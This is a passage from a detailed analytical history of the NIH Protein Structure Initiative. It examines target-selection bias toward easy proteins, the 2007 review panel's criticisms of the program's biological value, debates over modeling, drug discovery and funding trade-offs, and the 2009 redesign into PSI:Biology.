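Some kinds of protein failed much more often than others, so these losses changed what the program learned about as well as making it more expensive.

Membrane proteins sit in the fatty layer around a cell and are hard to keep intact outside it. The Berkeley center excluded them from the start. Michalska and Joachimiak list two PSI groups whose names show that they specialized in membrane proteins. Together these groups deposited 122 structures, less than 2 percent of the listed PSI groups' total. The planners had expected at least 20 percent of gene products to be membrane proteins. Other groups may have solved some too, but hardly enough to close the gap.

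Proteins that work in complexes were also at a disadvantage, because the production line handled one gene at a time. The 2007 panel pointed out to NIGMS that many proteins do not fold or function without their partners. Berkeley left out ribosomal proteins because it expected them to be unstable on their own.

Human proteins often failed because *E. coli* could not make them properly. A German project obtained only 18 percent of the full-length human proteins it tried to make in the bacterium in soluble, purified form, according to *Structural genomics of human proteins*. A random sample would probably have done worse, since the project had chosen its proteins partly for their favorable properties. *Target selection of soluble protein complexes for structural proteomics studies* cites a solubility figure of 20 percent for proteins from a roundworm. Berkeley purified 60 percent of the proteins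 it cloned, though it had filtered out the difficult ones first.

The bias grew stronger as the centers learned from their failures. *The challenge of protein structure determination* (Slabinski, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2007) combined features of proteins associated with successful production and crystallization into a score for how likely a protein was to crystallize. The Joint Center for Structural Genomics (JCSG), a large center in California, used the score to choose targets. This raised its success rate and lowered its costs, but also steered the center away from the kinds of protein that had failed before.

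The great majority of the JCSG's first 1,000 structures came from bacteria. In *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*, Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues (2010) attribute this to the center having built and tested its production line on bacterial proteins. The 2007 panel similarly wrote that the whole program's pipeline "favors proteins whose structures can be solved readily".

Some researchers thought this criticism unfair. *Natively Unstructured Loops Differ from Other Loops*, a 2007 paper, rejects the charge that the centers went for "low-hanging fruits" and argues that they succeeded where many small studies had failed. It points out that ordinary laboratories also avoided membrane proteins and proteins with unstructured regions. Slabinski and colleagues found that much the same features seemed to matter in ordinary laboratories.

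The PSI did not create the bias toward easy proteins, but its centers had little reason to persist with hard ones, because they could meet their targets with any novel structure. An ordinary laboratory often does have a reason, because it wants to know how a particular protein works.

The better defense of choosing easy proteins is that modelers can use them to work out the approximate shapes of harder relatives, such as a human protein from a bacterial one, though this works only for families that have easy members. Marsden, Lewis and Orengo (2007), in *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes*, treated families as accessible to high-throughput centers if they contained several related proteins from bacteria or archaea, which excludes families found only in animals and plants.

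### What a center gives up by attempting harder proteins

When NIGMS announced the large PSI-2 awards in July 2005, Montelione told Science, for its article *Awards Announced for Protein Structures*, that his center succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts on bacterial proteins. The rate was 1 percent for proteins from eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as yeast, plants and people. At those rates, a center that switched from bacterial to eukaryotic proteins would solve a tenth as many structures with the same number of attempts.

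Suppose a center can afford 1,000 attempts, and a eukaryotic structure is worth 20 bacterial ones to biologists. The 20 is invented for the example. The last column gives the total value in units of one bacterial structure.

| Attempts | Bacterial structures | Eukaryotic structures | Total count | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bacterial | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 of each | 50 | 5 | 55 | 150 |
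| 1,000 eukaryotic | 0 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

If the center splits its attempts evenly, it produces 50 percent more value, but its count falls by 45 percent. That choice would have been dangerous for the center's head in PSI-2, where program directors could recommend cutting the funds of a center that missed its milestones.

The result depends on how many bacterial structures a eukaryotic one is worth. The break-even value is 10, the ratio of the two success rates. If a eukaryotic structure is worth only five bacterial ones, the even split has a value of 75, and the center should stay with bacteria, which also maximizes the number of structures solved.

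The example also assumes that every attempt costs the same, which fits the few cost figures available. Lance Stewart, who led one of the specialized centers, told Science that a bacterial structure could cost $100,000 and a eukaryotic one up to ten times as much. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each structure costs $100,000, an attempt costs $10,000. An attempt also costs $10,000 if one in a hundred succeeds and each structure costs $1 million. But Stewart's higher figure was an upper limit, and he worked at a different organization from Montelione. The cost of an attempt also depends on the stage at which it fails, since a protein that never dissolves uses no synchrotron time.

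Another assumption is that the tenth eukaryotic structure is worth as much as the first, which is why an all-eukaryotic program looks best in the table. That result shouldn't be taken literally, because a real program would get diminishing returns from either kind of protein and should include some of both.

Success rates also vary more than the simple split between bacteria and eukaryotes suggests. A Seattle center that worked on infectious diseases, funded by another part of NIH, found almost no difference in solubility between the two groups, at 57 and 56 percent. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* reports that the center's overall success rate was about 6 percent, ranging from 1 to 18 percent between genera (groups of closely related species). Many of its eukaryotes were single-celled parasites, so the comparison may be a poor guide to human proteins. Still, if the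 true ratio for some useful group of eukaryotes was closer to two than to ten, a center could have attempted them without lowering its count nearly as much.

The success rates could also change. Montelione expected better technology to raise his eukaryotic success rate, and his center planned to work on networks of proteins involved in cancer. But a center has to attempt hard proteins to get better at them, and it solves fewer structures in the meantime.

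### Who chose the targets

During PSI-2, a Target Selection Committee drew up the main list of targets. Its members included the heads of the four large centers, according to NIGMS's *Joint Meeting of the Research Center Directors and the Protein Structure Initiative*, a report on a December 2005 meeting. The committee began by assigning each large center about 300 targets from the roughly 1,260 largest families in the Pfam database. The program's advisory committee admitted that the division might not be perfect, but it gave the centers work for the next year or so while the Target Selection Committee refined the list. The advisers also stressed that the PSI was not claiming these families for itself and would welcome help from other laboratories.

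The center heads made sense as committee members because they knew best what their laboratories could do. But NIGMS would also judge them by the number of structures they produced. The list limited their freedom to choose easy proteins, because it was based on the size of a protein family and not on how readily its members crystallized. Within a family, a center could still pick the member that was easiest to solve.

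The 2007 panel noted that the committee included no cell biologists or geneticists. It thought the committee's discussions needed leaders from fields such as pharmacology, physiology and molecular evolution. Since the program measured its success by novel structures, the panel was not surprised that the committee had not chosen targets for their biological importance.

Biologists had some influence through the roughly 30 percent of the large centers' effort that went to biomedical themes and outside nominations. Most targets on the main list came from large protein families with no known structure, or from poorly covered branches of very large and varied families. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* acknowledges that the centers selected many of these targets regardless of their function.

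When NIGMS chose the centers for PSI-2, it did not include the pilot center for tuberculosis. That center was part of an international consortium that, according to Michalska and Joachimiak, worked only on tuberculosis proteins that had a known function or might be drug targets. The 2007 panel described the group of scientists around the center as vibrant, broad and focused on a biological question, and cited the center as proof that a structural genomics program could have close ties to biology.

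The panel did not say why NIGMS left the tuberculosis center out. The review criteria may partly explain it, because they dealt mostly with production and gave little weight to a center's active community of users. But the center may also have been weaker than its rivals in other ways. The consortium continued with money from various sources, and Michalska and Joachimiak credit it with 344 structures.

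### What the program gained from easy proteins

The PSI had good reasons to begin with easy proteins, as the planners had suggested in 1998. A team that is still building a production line needs a steady supply of proteins that should get through it. Otherwise, the team cannot tell whether the protein or the equipment caused a failure.

Large numbers of samples also let the centers test accepted laboratory methods. Elsliger and colleagues write that the JCSG tried such methods on thousands to tens of thousands of samples and kept the ones that worked. Proteins that the center had found challenging in PSI-1 were fairly routine by PSI-2. The estimated cost of a structure also fell, from $670,000 in the first year to $180,000 in the fourth, according to NIGMS's *Joint Meeting of the Research Center PIs and the PSI Advisory Council* (2004).

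Some of the new methods were designed to rescue proteins that had failed. Staff at Berkeley dissolved ten proteins that had formed insoluble lumps, using a chemical, and tried to refold them on a purification column. Seven refolded, and six of those produced crystals, though of varying quality. In another test, the center searched for a better solution in which to keep 14 proteins that clumped when concentrated. It improved 11 of the samples and could then crystallize nine of the proteins.

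*In Situ Proteolysis to Generate Crystals for Structure Determination* (Wernimont and Edwards, 2009) describes a simpler method, adding a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme to the crystallization drops. The enzyme can trim off floppy parts that keep the molecules from packing together. The method produced structures for ten of 69 proteins for which every earlier attempt had failed. Wernimont and Edwards, who worked partly at the Midwest center, later tested it on more than 270 others.

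NIGMS also had the six specialized centers working on hard proteins. By 2007 the panel considered the program's work on producing membrane proteins promising, but it had not yet led to many publishable results.

The technology spread beyond the program. Robots that mount and center crystals became standard at many synchrotrons, and about 75 percent of users at the Stanford synchrotron were collecting data remotely from their laboratories. Other scientists adopted crystallography software that the PSI had helped pay for, including PHENIX. The centers had published about 500 papers on methods, which averaged 15 citations each. Many scientists told the panel that they thought the methods were worth more than the structures. *High-Throughput Crystallization Pipeline at the Crystallography Core Facility of the Institut Pasteur*, written outside the program after it had ended, also says that structural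 biologists had certainly benefited.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the PSI. Some of the technologies were already being developed in 2000, and several had other funders. The panel did not try to separate the PSI's contribution from the others. It concluded that the PSI had driven the development of many new technologies, but called most of the advances evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

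The progress was also uneven. The panel was most impressed with the crystallography and how the centers had joined all the steps into one production line. It considered the supply of soluble protein the narrowest bottleneck in structural biology, and it heard disappointment that the PSI had produced no major innovations for difficult soluble proteins, such as those from eukaryotes. Some scientists suspected that automation was the wrong approach for such proteins and for large complexes, which need patient adjustment one at a time. The panel could not tell whether they were right or just resistant to new methods.

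If they were right, the plan to solve the easy proteins first had a flaw the planners did not foresee. Easy proteins were good for developing faster ways to get from a crystal to a structure, and those methods work just as well on a human protein once somebody has crystallized it. But researchers don't learn much about how to produce a protein that *E. coli* cannot make by working on one that it makes readily.

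## Whether biologists could use the structures

By the fall of 2007 the centers had solved about 2,700 structures, mostly of proteins that were easy to make and crystallize. The panel NIGMS convened that year had to judge, among other things, whether these structures helped biologists.

The institute's advisory council had asked for an assessment of every large NIGMS grant program, and the PSI came first. Berg told the panel to examine the program's original goals, the technology it had developed, and what its structures had contributed or might contribute to other research, including biology in general.

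Janet Smith, a structural biologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the panel of nine. It included Levitt, whose novelty measure favored the program, and Catherine Peishoff, a vice president for computational and structural chemistry at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. None of the heads of the four large centers was a member. Five of the nine, a vice president and four investigators, belonged to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder. The institute backs individual scientists and lets them choose their own problems, which is very different from how the program organized research.

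The panel collected opinions from other scientists as well as data from the centers. NIGMS's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2007) gave those scientists four weeks to comment. Thomas Terwilliger, a PSI scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, emailed fellow crystallographers urging them to reply. He listed the program's accomplishments and warned that grants would be harder to win if it ended. The respondents were therefore self-selected, and some had a supporter's talking points. Even so, the panel reported that a clear majority, including people who liked the program, criticized its lack of biological relevance, though it did not say how many people had replied.

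The panel met at NIH for one day, September 24. The program's scientists and staff had two hours to present their case and half an hour for questions. Three skeptics, Walter Chazin, Philip Cole and Stephen Harrison, had an hour and a half. The panel spent the afternoon deliberating.

The panel mostly approved of the centers' progress toward the goals NIGMS had set but criticized the goals themselves. It urged NIH to fundamentally rethink them, and suggested smaller projects tied closely to biological function, more work on computational methods, and continued support for centers that developed technology.

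Petsko, who had warned in 1999 against overselling the program, wanted it closed. In *An idea whose time has gone*, Petsko (2007) argued that NIGMS had lowered its goals when the pilot phase fell short, and that the new goals were so loose that the centers could hardly miss them. That criticism doesn't fit the numerical production goals, which the centers missed. It better fits another PSI-2 goal, helping the wider scientific community use the structures, which the panel called "diffuse and difficult to define".

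### What an assigned function shows

The panel's central complaint was that the structures were "by and large divorced from biological function". It thought the comparison with genome sequencing was poor. A gene's sequence is informative by itself because it specifies the protein's amino acids. But a protein works by joining other proteins, binding small molecules or changing shape, often after the cell has attached chemical groups to it, and the structure of one isolated domain is not a reliable guide to any of this. The panel acknowledged a few successes, such as the recent discovery of what a previously uncharacterized protein acts on, but thought most PSI structures had given almost no insight into function.

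Berg replied that the complaint was true of only some structures. Scientists had assigned a function to about 35 percent by experiment and to another 45 percent by computer. If those shares held for all 2,700 structures, about 950 had a function assigned by experiment, 1,200 had one assigned by computer, and 550 had no assigned function.

These figures show that biologists had some idea what most of the proteins did, but not that they had learned this from the structures. A biochemist can often establish a protein's function without knowing its structure, and may have done so years before a center solved the structure. A computer can also assign a function without a structure, by finding a similar sequence whose function is already known and copying the label. A center could therefore reach 80 percent just by choosing proteins that already had labels.

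The labels also vary in quality. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG*, published in 2011, classifies the functions of the Midwest center's proteins as known for 31 percent, putative for 48 percent, possible for 14 percent and unknown for 7 percent. The first two add up to 79 percent, almost the same as Berg's total for the whole program. About 62 percent of the proteins had a label for molecular function from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology, but only 2 percent had one backed by the most reliable evidence. Software had inferred the other labels. Many were clearly educated guesses, although requiring the best evidence would be too strict because few databases record evidence at all. Some were also too vague to help much, such as one indicating only that a protein binds iron.

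A better test is how often a structure suggested a protein's function when the sequence could not. The Midwest center had 78 proteins whose sequences did not indicate a function. The program ProFunc searched their structures for small clusters of amino acids that resembled clusters in other solved proteins. It proposed a function for all 78, but rated only one proposal as certain and 17 as probable. Those 18 proteins were less than 2 percent of the center's total, although ProFunc also helped narrow the possibilities for others.

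One of the 78 was a protein from *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that can cause food poisoning. Part of its structure closely matched the active site of diphtheria toxin, and it had weaker matches to two other bacterial toxins. As the planners had hoped, the structure gave biologists a specific idea to test that they could not have gotten from the sequence, namely that the protein is a toxin.

Petsko thought that copying functional labels between related proteins could do harm. He argued that two proteins less than about 50 percent identical are quite likely to have different functions, so a large catalog of structures might spread errors.

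The heads of the four large centers defended the program in the journal *Structure* in January 2008. Their paper, *Contributions to the NIH-NIGMS Protein Structure Initiative from the PSI Production Centers* (Burley, Joachimiak and colleagues, 2008), starts from the premise that a protein's three-dimensional structure dictates its function. The critics did not dispute this, but they doubted that a biologist could infer the function from the structure without other experiments.

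The center heads had a stronger argument. According to Science, they said that novel structures complement traditional structural biology rather than answer the same questions. A scientist is unlikely to win a grant to study a protein that nobody knows anything about, so someone has to explore without a hypothesis. Krishna, Weekes and colleagues (2010) write in *TOPSAN* that the centers chose many proteins because their function was unknown. But this is hard to reconcile with Berg's defense. If the purpose was exploration, the most interesting structures were the 20 percent with no assigned function, and a high share of labeled proteins was not a point in the program's favor.

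Berg showed that "divorced from biological function" was too broad a description of the proteins. He did not answer the panel's claim that most of the structures added little to what biologists knew about function, though the panel had not measured how much they added. Later figures from the Midwest center mostly support the panel.

### Whether better models were ever the goal

The planners expected most biologists to use a homology model of the protein they were interested in, built from the solved structure of a relative. The panel wrote that the PSI's new structures had not significantly improved the accuracy of such models. Modelers could often match a sequence to the right fold, but they could not reliably predict how the protein changes shape, how a small molecule binds to it, or the structure of parts that the solved relative lacks. Assembling a model of a whole protein from its separate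 domains was even harder.

Moult called this criticism "a complete red herring" in an interview with Science. He said the program was supposed to let modelers apply existing methods to more proteins, which they had undoubtedly done, and was never meant to make the models more accurate.

NIGMS's own wording partly supports both sides. A January 2007 NIGMS mission statement listed "broad structural coverage of protein sequences through homology modeling" among the program's primary goals, so Moult was right about what NIGMS had asked the centers to do. But the long-range goal was to make "atomic-level structures of most proteins" easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. More coverage alone would not have achieved this, because a rough model based on a distant relative falls well short of an atomic-level structure. The program would have needed either much better modeling methods or far more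 solved structures than anyone was planning.

The panel also thought the program had spent too little on modeling. Spending on computational methods was a small fraction of spending on experiments, which may have made the structures less valuable than they could have been. Sali, himself a modeler, agreed that the support had been "a little slow" in coming. This is an argument for shifting money toward modelers, but not necessarily for solving fewer structures.

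Models were getting better. Moult ran the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years in which modelers predict the structures of proteins that experimenters are solving at the same time. He called the results of the first contest, in 1994, embarrassing. By 2002, 60 percent of the models were close enough to the real structures to add useful information, and by 2006, 80 percent were.

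It is less clear how much of this was due to the PSI. Berg pointed out that the program had supplied most of the structures for the latest contest. But the organizers used them partly because they could count on the centers to solve particular proteins within the contest's four months. Test cases can help modelers improve, but supplying them doesn't show that the new structures made the models more accurate. Moult thought the PSI had made a "very significant contribution" but was not the only cause. A fair test would have run the same methods with and without the PSI's structures in the archive, but neither side cited one.

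Berg also said that the accuracy a biologist needs depends on the question. Studying a particular chemical interaction takes a highly accurate model, but a rough one can show where a mutation falls in a protein. For example, only two of the Midwest center's structures were of human proteins, but modelers could use 152 of the structures as templates for 867 human proteins and then see where known genetic variants lay. Some of these models didn't depend on the center, because another laboratory had solved the structure of a closer relative. Geneticists could study all 867 proteins this way, but they may have studied far fewer.

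Computer models also gained a new use in crystallography. Crystallographers often recover the phases missing from their X-ray data by using the solved structure of a closely related protein. In November 2007, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that they could sometimes use a refined computer model instead. The panel mentioned this work as a notable exception to the slow progress in modeling, but Baker said it was not yet an established method.

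### Why a drug project needs its own target

According to Petsko, NIGMS's website listed faster identification of promising new medicines among the program's expected benefits. The panel found that the structures had "minimal impact" on drug development.

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so the chemists who design them need to know the pocket's exact shape. The panel gave two reasons why the structure of a related protein is rarely good enough. First, proteins that are less than about 80 percent identical differ in detail even at the active site. Second, proteins are flexible, and the same pocket can have different shapes depending on what the protein has bound or how the cell has modified it. Chemists therefore need the structure of the target itself or a very close relative, often in a particular state.

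This requirement conflicts with the PSI's definition of novelty. A solved structure cannot guide drug design for a protein that is only 50 percent identical to the solved one, but the PSI would not count that protein's own structure as novel. It also would not count a second structure of a known target in a different state.

Petsko's example was Gleevec, a leukemia drug made by Novartis. Gleevec blocks an enzyme by binding to its closed form, but only the structure of the open form was available while Novartis was developing the drug. The example shows that a structure of the right protein can still be of no help. But Novartis developed the drug anyway, so the example doesn't show that having the right structure is essential. HIV protease is a better example of what the right structure can do. Scientists used the structure of this enzyme, which the AIDS virus needs, to create the first protease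 inhibitors.

European structural biologists replied to Petsko in the same journal. In *An idea whose time has come*, Banci, Baumeister and colleagues (2007) conceded that until recently most people would have shared his doubts about models, but said that models were proving useful in a growing number of cases, including drug design. Their examples included a compound for anxiety and depression and an inhibitor of the SARS virus. They did not say whether either compound depended on a structure from a structural genomics center, and they acknowledged that no such structure had yet led to a drug in clinical use. The lack of a drug is weak evidence against the program, since drugs usually take more than a decade to develop and the PSI was seven years old.

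Terwilliger had more direct evidence. He wrote that the tuberculosis consortium, which the PSI had started, had solved two-thirds of the archive's structures from the tuberculosis bacterium, and that drug researchers were using nine of the consortium's structures. The second figure is one of the few in the dispute that measures use. It also fits the panel's reasoning, because the consortium had chosen its proteins partly because they were possible drug targets.

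Petsko also argued that if the structures were valuable to drug companies, the companies could easily have paid for them. This argument is weakened by the fact that a company has little reason to pay for data its competitors will get free. But companies were already helping to fund the Structural Genomics Consortium, an international project separate from the PSI that solved proteins related to human health. They were apparently willing to pay for structures in bulk if someone chose the proteins with medicine in mind. The panel's criticism about drugs was its best supported by 2008, at least for proteins that the centers had chosen for their novelty.

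### Structures that few biologists heard about

The panel wrote that most biologists did not use the Protein Data Bank and lacked the training to interpret the structures in it. They usually relied on the structural biologists who had solved a protein's structure to explain it in a paper.

Krishna and colleagues, who worked at the JCSG, reported that by 2010 only about 20 percent of the program's nearly 5,000 structures had appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. For structures solved in the previous three years, the share was 5 to 10 percent. Papers on some of these recent structures may have come out later, but Krishna and colleagues attributed the low share to the faster pace of production in PSI-2. Centers had to divide their resources between meeting production schedules and doing follow-up studies and writing papers. A center that met its production target by writing fewer papers would have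 looked more successful by the program's main measure.

The panel thought that a program producing structures in bulk also needed to distribute them in bulk, and that NIGMS should have set up a way to do so at the start. The program's shared database, the Knowledgebase, went online in March 2008, more than seven years after the first grants. The repository for clones, the copied genes that other laboratories could order instead of making their own, was also late. When NIH announced funding for it in *Protein Structure Initiative Launches New Resources* (2006), the centers had already made more than 100,000 clones. The repository's budget was $5.4 million over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, compared with about $65 million a year for all the PSI-2 centers. When the panel wrote its report, only three institutions had completed the legal agreements for sharing their materials.

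Berg replied that scientists had always been able to get information and materials from the individual centers, because the grants required the centers to provide them. He agreed that scientists needed a central source, and said both resources were now running after delays. But the panel had found no searchable lists of materials on the large centers' websites, so a biologist would have had to know what to ask for.

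The panel also received a table of requests for materials. Only two pilot centers had received many requests for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry cloned genes, and NIGMS had funded neither of them in PSI-2. The requests to the PSI-2 centers were mostly unimpressive. The panel could not tell how many requests the centers had filled, and demand for plasmids is only one sign of use. Still, NIGMS had little other data on what outsiders wanted from the program.

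Some centers were trying to fix the problem. In 2006 the JCSG launched TOPSAN, a wiki where any registered scientist could add notes about a protein. Fewer than a quarter of the center's structures had notes when the panel looked, but by May 2010 all of them did. The typical entry was about 150 words.

TOPSAN sometimes helped a structure reach someone who could interpret it. The JCSG had solved the structures of two related bacterial proteins of unknown function. A specialist in protein classification pointed out on the site that the proteins' parts were arranged quite differently even though their sequences were 54 percent identical. Another scientist, who developed software for modeling membrane proteins, thought they probably interacted with membranes. Their discussions with the center led to a paper predicting that the proteins carry oily compounds through water. The structures became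 useful, at least as a source of hypotheses, only after several experts had spent time on them. The first observation also supports the panel's warning about models, since a model of one protein based on the other would have had the wrong arrangement.

Nobody seriously disputed that the structures had been poorly distributed, which makes it harder to tell how useful they were. If few biologists used them, the structures may have had little to offer, or the biologists may not have known about them. The panel blamed both, but its evidence could not show how much each mattered. This problem weakens the panel's survey of scientists more than its arguments about function and drugs, which did not depend on how many people had used the structures.

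### What else the money could have bought

Even a useful program can be a poor choice if the money would do more good elsewhere. Petsko estimated that the PSI's $60 million a year would pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants. At a typical NIH institute, he wrote, it would raise the payline by about 6 percentile points. (The payline is the cutoff in reviewers' rankings above which an institute funds applications.)

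Berg gave a much smaller figure. He told Science that if NIGMS closed the program, the money would return to the institute's general budget rather than go directly to structural biologists. Their individual grants would rise from about 6.3 percent of the budget to perhaps 6.7 percent. Terwilliger had similarly calculated that structural biology would gain about $4.5 million. He put the PSI at $66 million a year, or 3.5 percent of NIGMS's budget, and reasoned that other programs would grow by about 3.5 percent without it.

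The estimates are easier to compare in dollars. Terwilliger's figures imply an NIGMS budget of about $1.9 billion, so Berg's increase of 0.4 percentage points would be about $7.5 million a year. Petsko's estimate implies that a grant costs $300,000 to $600,000 a year.

| Estimate | Who would get the money | Amount per year | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsko | Scientists in any field | $60 million | 100–200 |
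| Berg | Structural biologists with individual grants | about $7.5 million | about 13–25, at Petsko's cost per grant |
| Terwilliger | Structural biologists outside the PSI | about $4.5 million | about 10 |

Petsko, Berg and Terwilliger largely agreed about the arithmetic, but Petsko asked how much other research the public was giving up, while Berg and Terwilliger asked how much structural biologists would gain if the PSI closed. Their answer was a good reply to the many critics who expected the money to go to small structural biology laboratories. It doesn't answer Petsko's question, because a grant to a cell biologist benefits biomedical research just as much as a grant to a crystallographer.

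Terwilliger added that about 120 PSI investigators, 40 with individual or project grants from the program and about 80 from the centers, would start competing for ordinary structural biology grants. Berg thought the net result could be "a pretty big negative" for structural biologists. Grant applicants had reason to worry, which may explain why some structural biologists who were unenthusiastic about the program did not want it to close. But more competition is not in itself a loss for the public, since PSI scientists would win grants only if reviewers preferred their new proposals to others.

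The panel estimated that the PSI received about 19 percent of what the main US funders spent on structural biology. Excluding what other laboratories spent on training and functional studies, it put the share at 26 to 31 percent and called it disproportionate. But according to Science, the PSI was contributing about 40 percent of the world's novel structures, which would make even 31 percent of US spending look like good value. Whether the share was too high depends on how much a novel structure was worth compared with a detailed study of a familiar protein, and neither side had a way to measure that.

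The estimate that the program's money could have funded 100 to 200 other research grants was fair, but Petsko had no comparable estimate of what those grants would have produced. He called hypothesis-driven grants the lifeblood of science, and most biologists would probably have agreed, but he was comparing the PSI's actual output with what he expected from those grants.

### How long to wait

The program's supporters also argued that it was too early to judge. Wilson told Science that the benefits in two to three years would be "very great" and include a better understanding of how protein families evolved. The European scientists pointed out that the Human Genome Project also had eminent critics early on.

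Smith drew the opposite lesson from the genome project. Biologists started using its data as soon as they came out, and nobody had to ask whether the project had been worthwhile. But this comparison is a bit unfair to the PSI because, as the panel had explained, biologists could work with gene sequences much more easily than with protein structures.

Baker's group was designing proteins to block toxins, and searched the entire archive for shapes that might fit the target. The search worked better with more structures to choose from, whether or not anyone knew what the proteins did in nature. Baker told Science he didn't think anyone had originally anticipated this use. Petsko had argued that with tens of thousands of structures already available, one more was likely to add little value. His argument is more convincing for near repeats than for unfamiliar shapes, which a designer like Baker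 might be missing.

A claim about future benefits is hard to refute because its supporters can always ask for more time. Wilson at least gave a date, but he did not say what biologists should be able to do by then that they could not in 2008. The two sides were closer on what to do next. Even Montelione agreed that a third phase should connect more directly with biologists' priorities. Petsko thought that redesigning the program with outside help would only prove that its leaders still did not know what it was for.

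NIGMS could not wait for the answer, because the existing grants ran until July 2010 and it would have to invite new applications in 2009 to avoid a gap in funding. Berg expected to decide by the end of 2008, and said that money for a third phase was "not a given".

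## How the program was redesigned and why it ended

NIGMS renewed the program in 2009 but changed how the centers chose their proteins. In 2013 it decided not to renew the program again. Complaints about biological value clearly led to the redesign. Their link to the closure is much weaker, though people often give them as the reason for that too.

### The alternatives in 2008

In October 2008 NIGMS brought about 30 scientists and administrators to Bethesda to discuss what the centers could do after PSI-2. Some worked in the program, and others had no previous connection with it. According to NIGMS's *Report of the Future Structural Genomics Initiatives Meeting*, the institute told them not to decide whether the program should continue, and not to focus on the balance between large programs and individual grants. These instructions excluded Petsko's question about what else the money could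 buy.

One option was to keep covering protein families. The case for this was stronger than a year earlier. Levitt, whose work the 2007 panel had used, reported in a new analysis that the number of single-domain families was leveling off at about 25,000. Experimenters had solved a structure for a quarter of them, and modelers could build at least a partial model for half of all known sequences. Of the 1,269 large families the centers had divided among themselves in 2005, a third now had a structure, and the PSI had supplied two-thirds of those structures.

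Finishing the survey looked more feasible than the panel had thought. But David Eisenberg, who chaired the meeting, listed an "apparent lack of interest" among biomedical researchers, the survey's intended users, as an objection to keeping coverage as the main goal.

The alternatives included protein complexes, membrane proteins, proteins from disease-causing microbes and proteins from eukaryotes. Eisenberg warned that a simple count of structures would be the wrong measure for complexes and eukaryotic proteins, because their structures would cost more and take longer to solve.

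The participants also discussed why the centers had done so little work on function. When NIGMS set up the program, it agreed with its advisory council that the centers would not compete with other biologists in that area. The rule protected ordinary laboratories, but it also contributed to the complaint that the structures had little to do with biology. By 2008 the Protein Data Bank held about 1,500 structures of unknown function.

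Frank Raushel described one way to reduce that backlog. His group and its collaborators used software to fit thousands of small molecules from living cells into an enzyme's structure, then tested the best candidates in the laboratory. They had used this method to work out what one protein from the heat-loving bacterium *Thermotoga maritima* does. But it required specialists in both computing and enzymes, whom the centers mostly lacked.

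Eisenberg called the program's outreach "a major failing". The new repository had filled 21 orders for 31 PSI clones. Harvard's larger plasmid collection, which ran the repository, had sent out about 13,000 plasmids in nine months. The PSI collection had only just opened and few biologists knew about it, so its order count was an early indication of demand, but NIGMS had few other measures of use.

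### Replacing the annual goals

In January 2009, the program's own advisory committee called the centers' capacity to solve structures "truly stunning". But it agreed with the 2007 panel that annual goals, including those for the number and cost of structures, would be "inappropriate" in any future call for applications. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative Advisory Committee (PSIAC)* (2009) instead proposes that centers choose their targets to answer a biomedical question and that applicants be required to explain how scientists would use the structures. Coverage could remain an aim if applicants showed what it would add to knowledge of function.

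The committee saw that this would put centers working on popular biological questions in competition with ordinary laboratories studying the same proteins on much smaller grants. It therefore proposed a separate competition for biological projects, open to any scientist. Reviewers would judge each project on its scientific importance and on whether it suited high-volume methods, and NIGMS would then assign the winning projects to centers.

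| Share of a large center's effort | PSI-2 | The committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | The program's shared list of protein families | Projects that biologists proposed and reviewers approved |
| About 15% | A biomedical theme of the center's choice | Biological questions of the center's choice |
| About 15% | Proteins that other scientists nominated | New technology |

This plan eliminated the 70 percent share for coverage and did not set aside a separate share for it. The advisory council approved NIGMS's version of the plan the same month. Technology Networks' *NIGMS Invites Biologists to Join High-Throughput Structure Initiative* quotes Berg calling the new phase, PSI:Biology, "a natural evolution".

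NIH published its call for new centers, *Centers for High-Throughput Structure Determination (U54)* (2009), in July. The agency conceded that the program might not be able to cover all protein sequences in the short term, but it kept coverage as a smaller goal. Coverage, technology and the centers' own themes shared the 30 percent of effort not reserved for collaborations.

In PSI-2, a center could solve any member of a protein family, but the new call required PSI:Biology centers to solve the exact protein their partner biologist wanted if they could. Otherwise, they had to solve as close a relative as possible and supply a model based on it. Centers also had to share the clones, proteins and procedures they produced, which could help a biologist even if the structure was never solved.

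But NIH still wanted each center to be able to solve about 200 structures a year, the same figure as before, although each would get only $7–8 million a year, compared with about $10 million in PSI-2. A center that solved 200 structures with $8 million would spend $40,000 on each, a third less than the 2004 call had allowed, and many of the proteins would be harder to solve. This comparison slightly overstates the cut, because the centers could get extra money through their partners' projects. NIH also acknowledged that the rate might fall as the proteins got harder, and promised to develop and enforce "equivalent metrics of best effort".

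NIGMS followed the committee's advice on choosing proteins much more fully than its advice on counting them. Reviewers now judged a biological project's value before a center started on it, which was an improvement, but they could not tell NIGMS afterwards whether the structures had helped.

### Measuring the new phase

The program's website listed the number of PSI:Biology structures, including how many came from humans and other eukaryotes. It also listed the phase's publications, their citations and the standing of the journals. *Quantification of the impact of PSI:Biology according to the annotations* (DePietro, Julfayev and McLaughlin, 2013) argued that the count of structures showed whether the centers were keeping up their pace, but not whether they were solving the structures of biologically important proteins. It proposed counting annotations, which are database labels that record,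 for example, a protein's function or a disease linked to it.

Researchers used databases outside the PSI and treated a protein as more biologically relevant if biologists had studied it more. Proteins from PSI:Biology had more labels of most kinds, including links to rare diseases, than proteins from the first two phases. More of them also came from humans and other mammals.

DePietro and colleagues then compared the 117 structures from partnerships with biologists to 5,613 that American scientists had solved outside structural genomics. The table gives the average number of labels per protein.

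| Type of label | Other US structures | Partnership structures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological process | 4.39 | 5.80 | 1.32 |
| Location in the cell | 1.89 | 1.77 | 0.93 |
| Molecular function | 1.96 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| Sequence variants | 0.37 | 0.74 | 2.01 |
| Disease | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.56 |
| Domains | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| Small molecules bound | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
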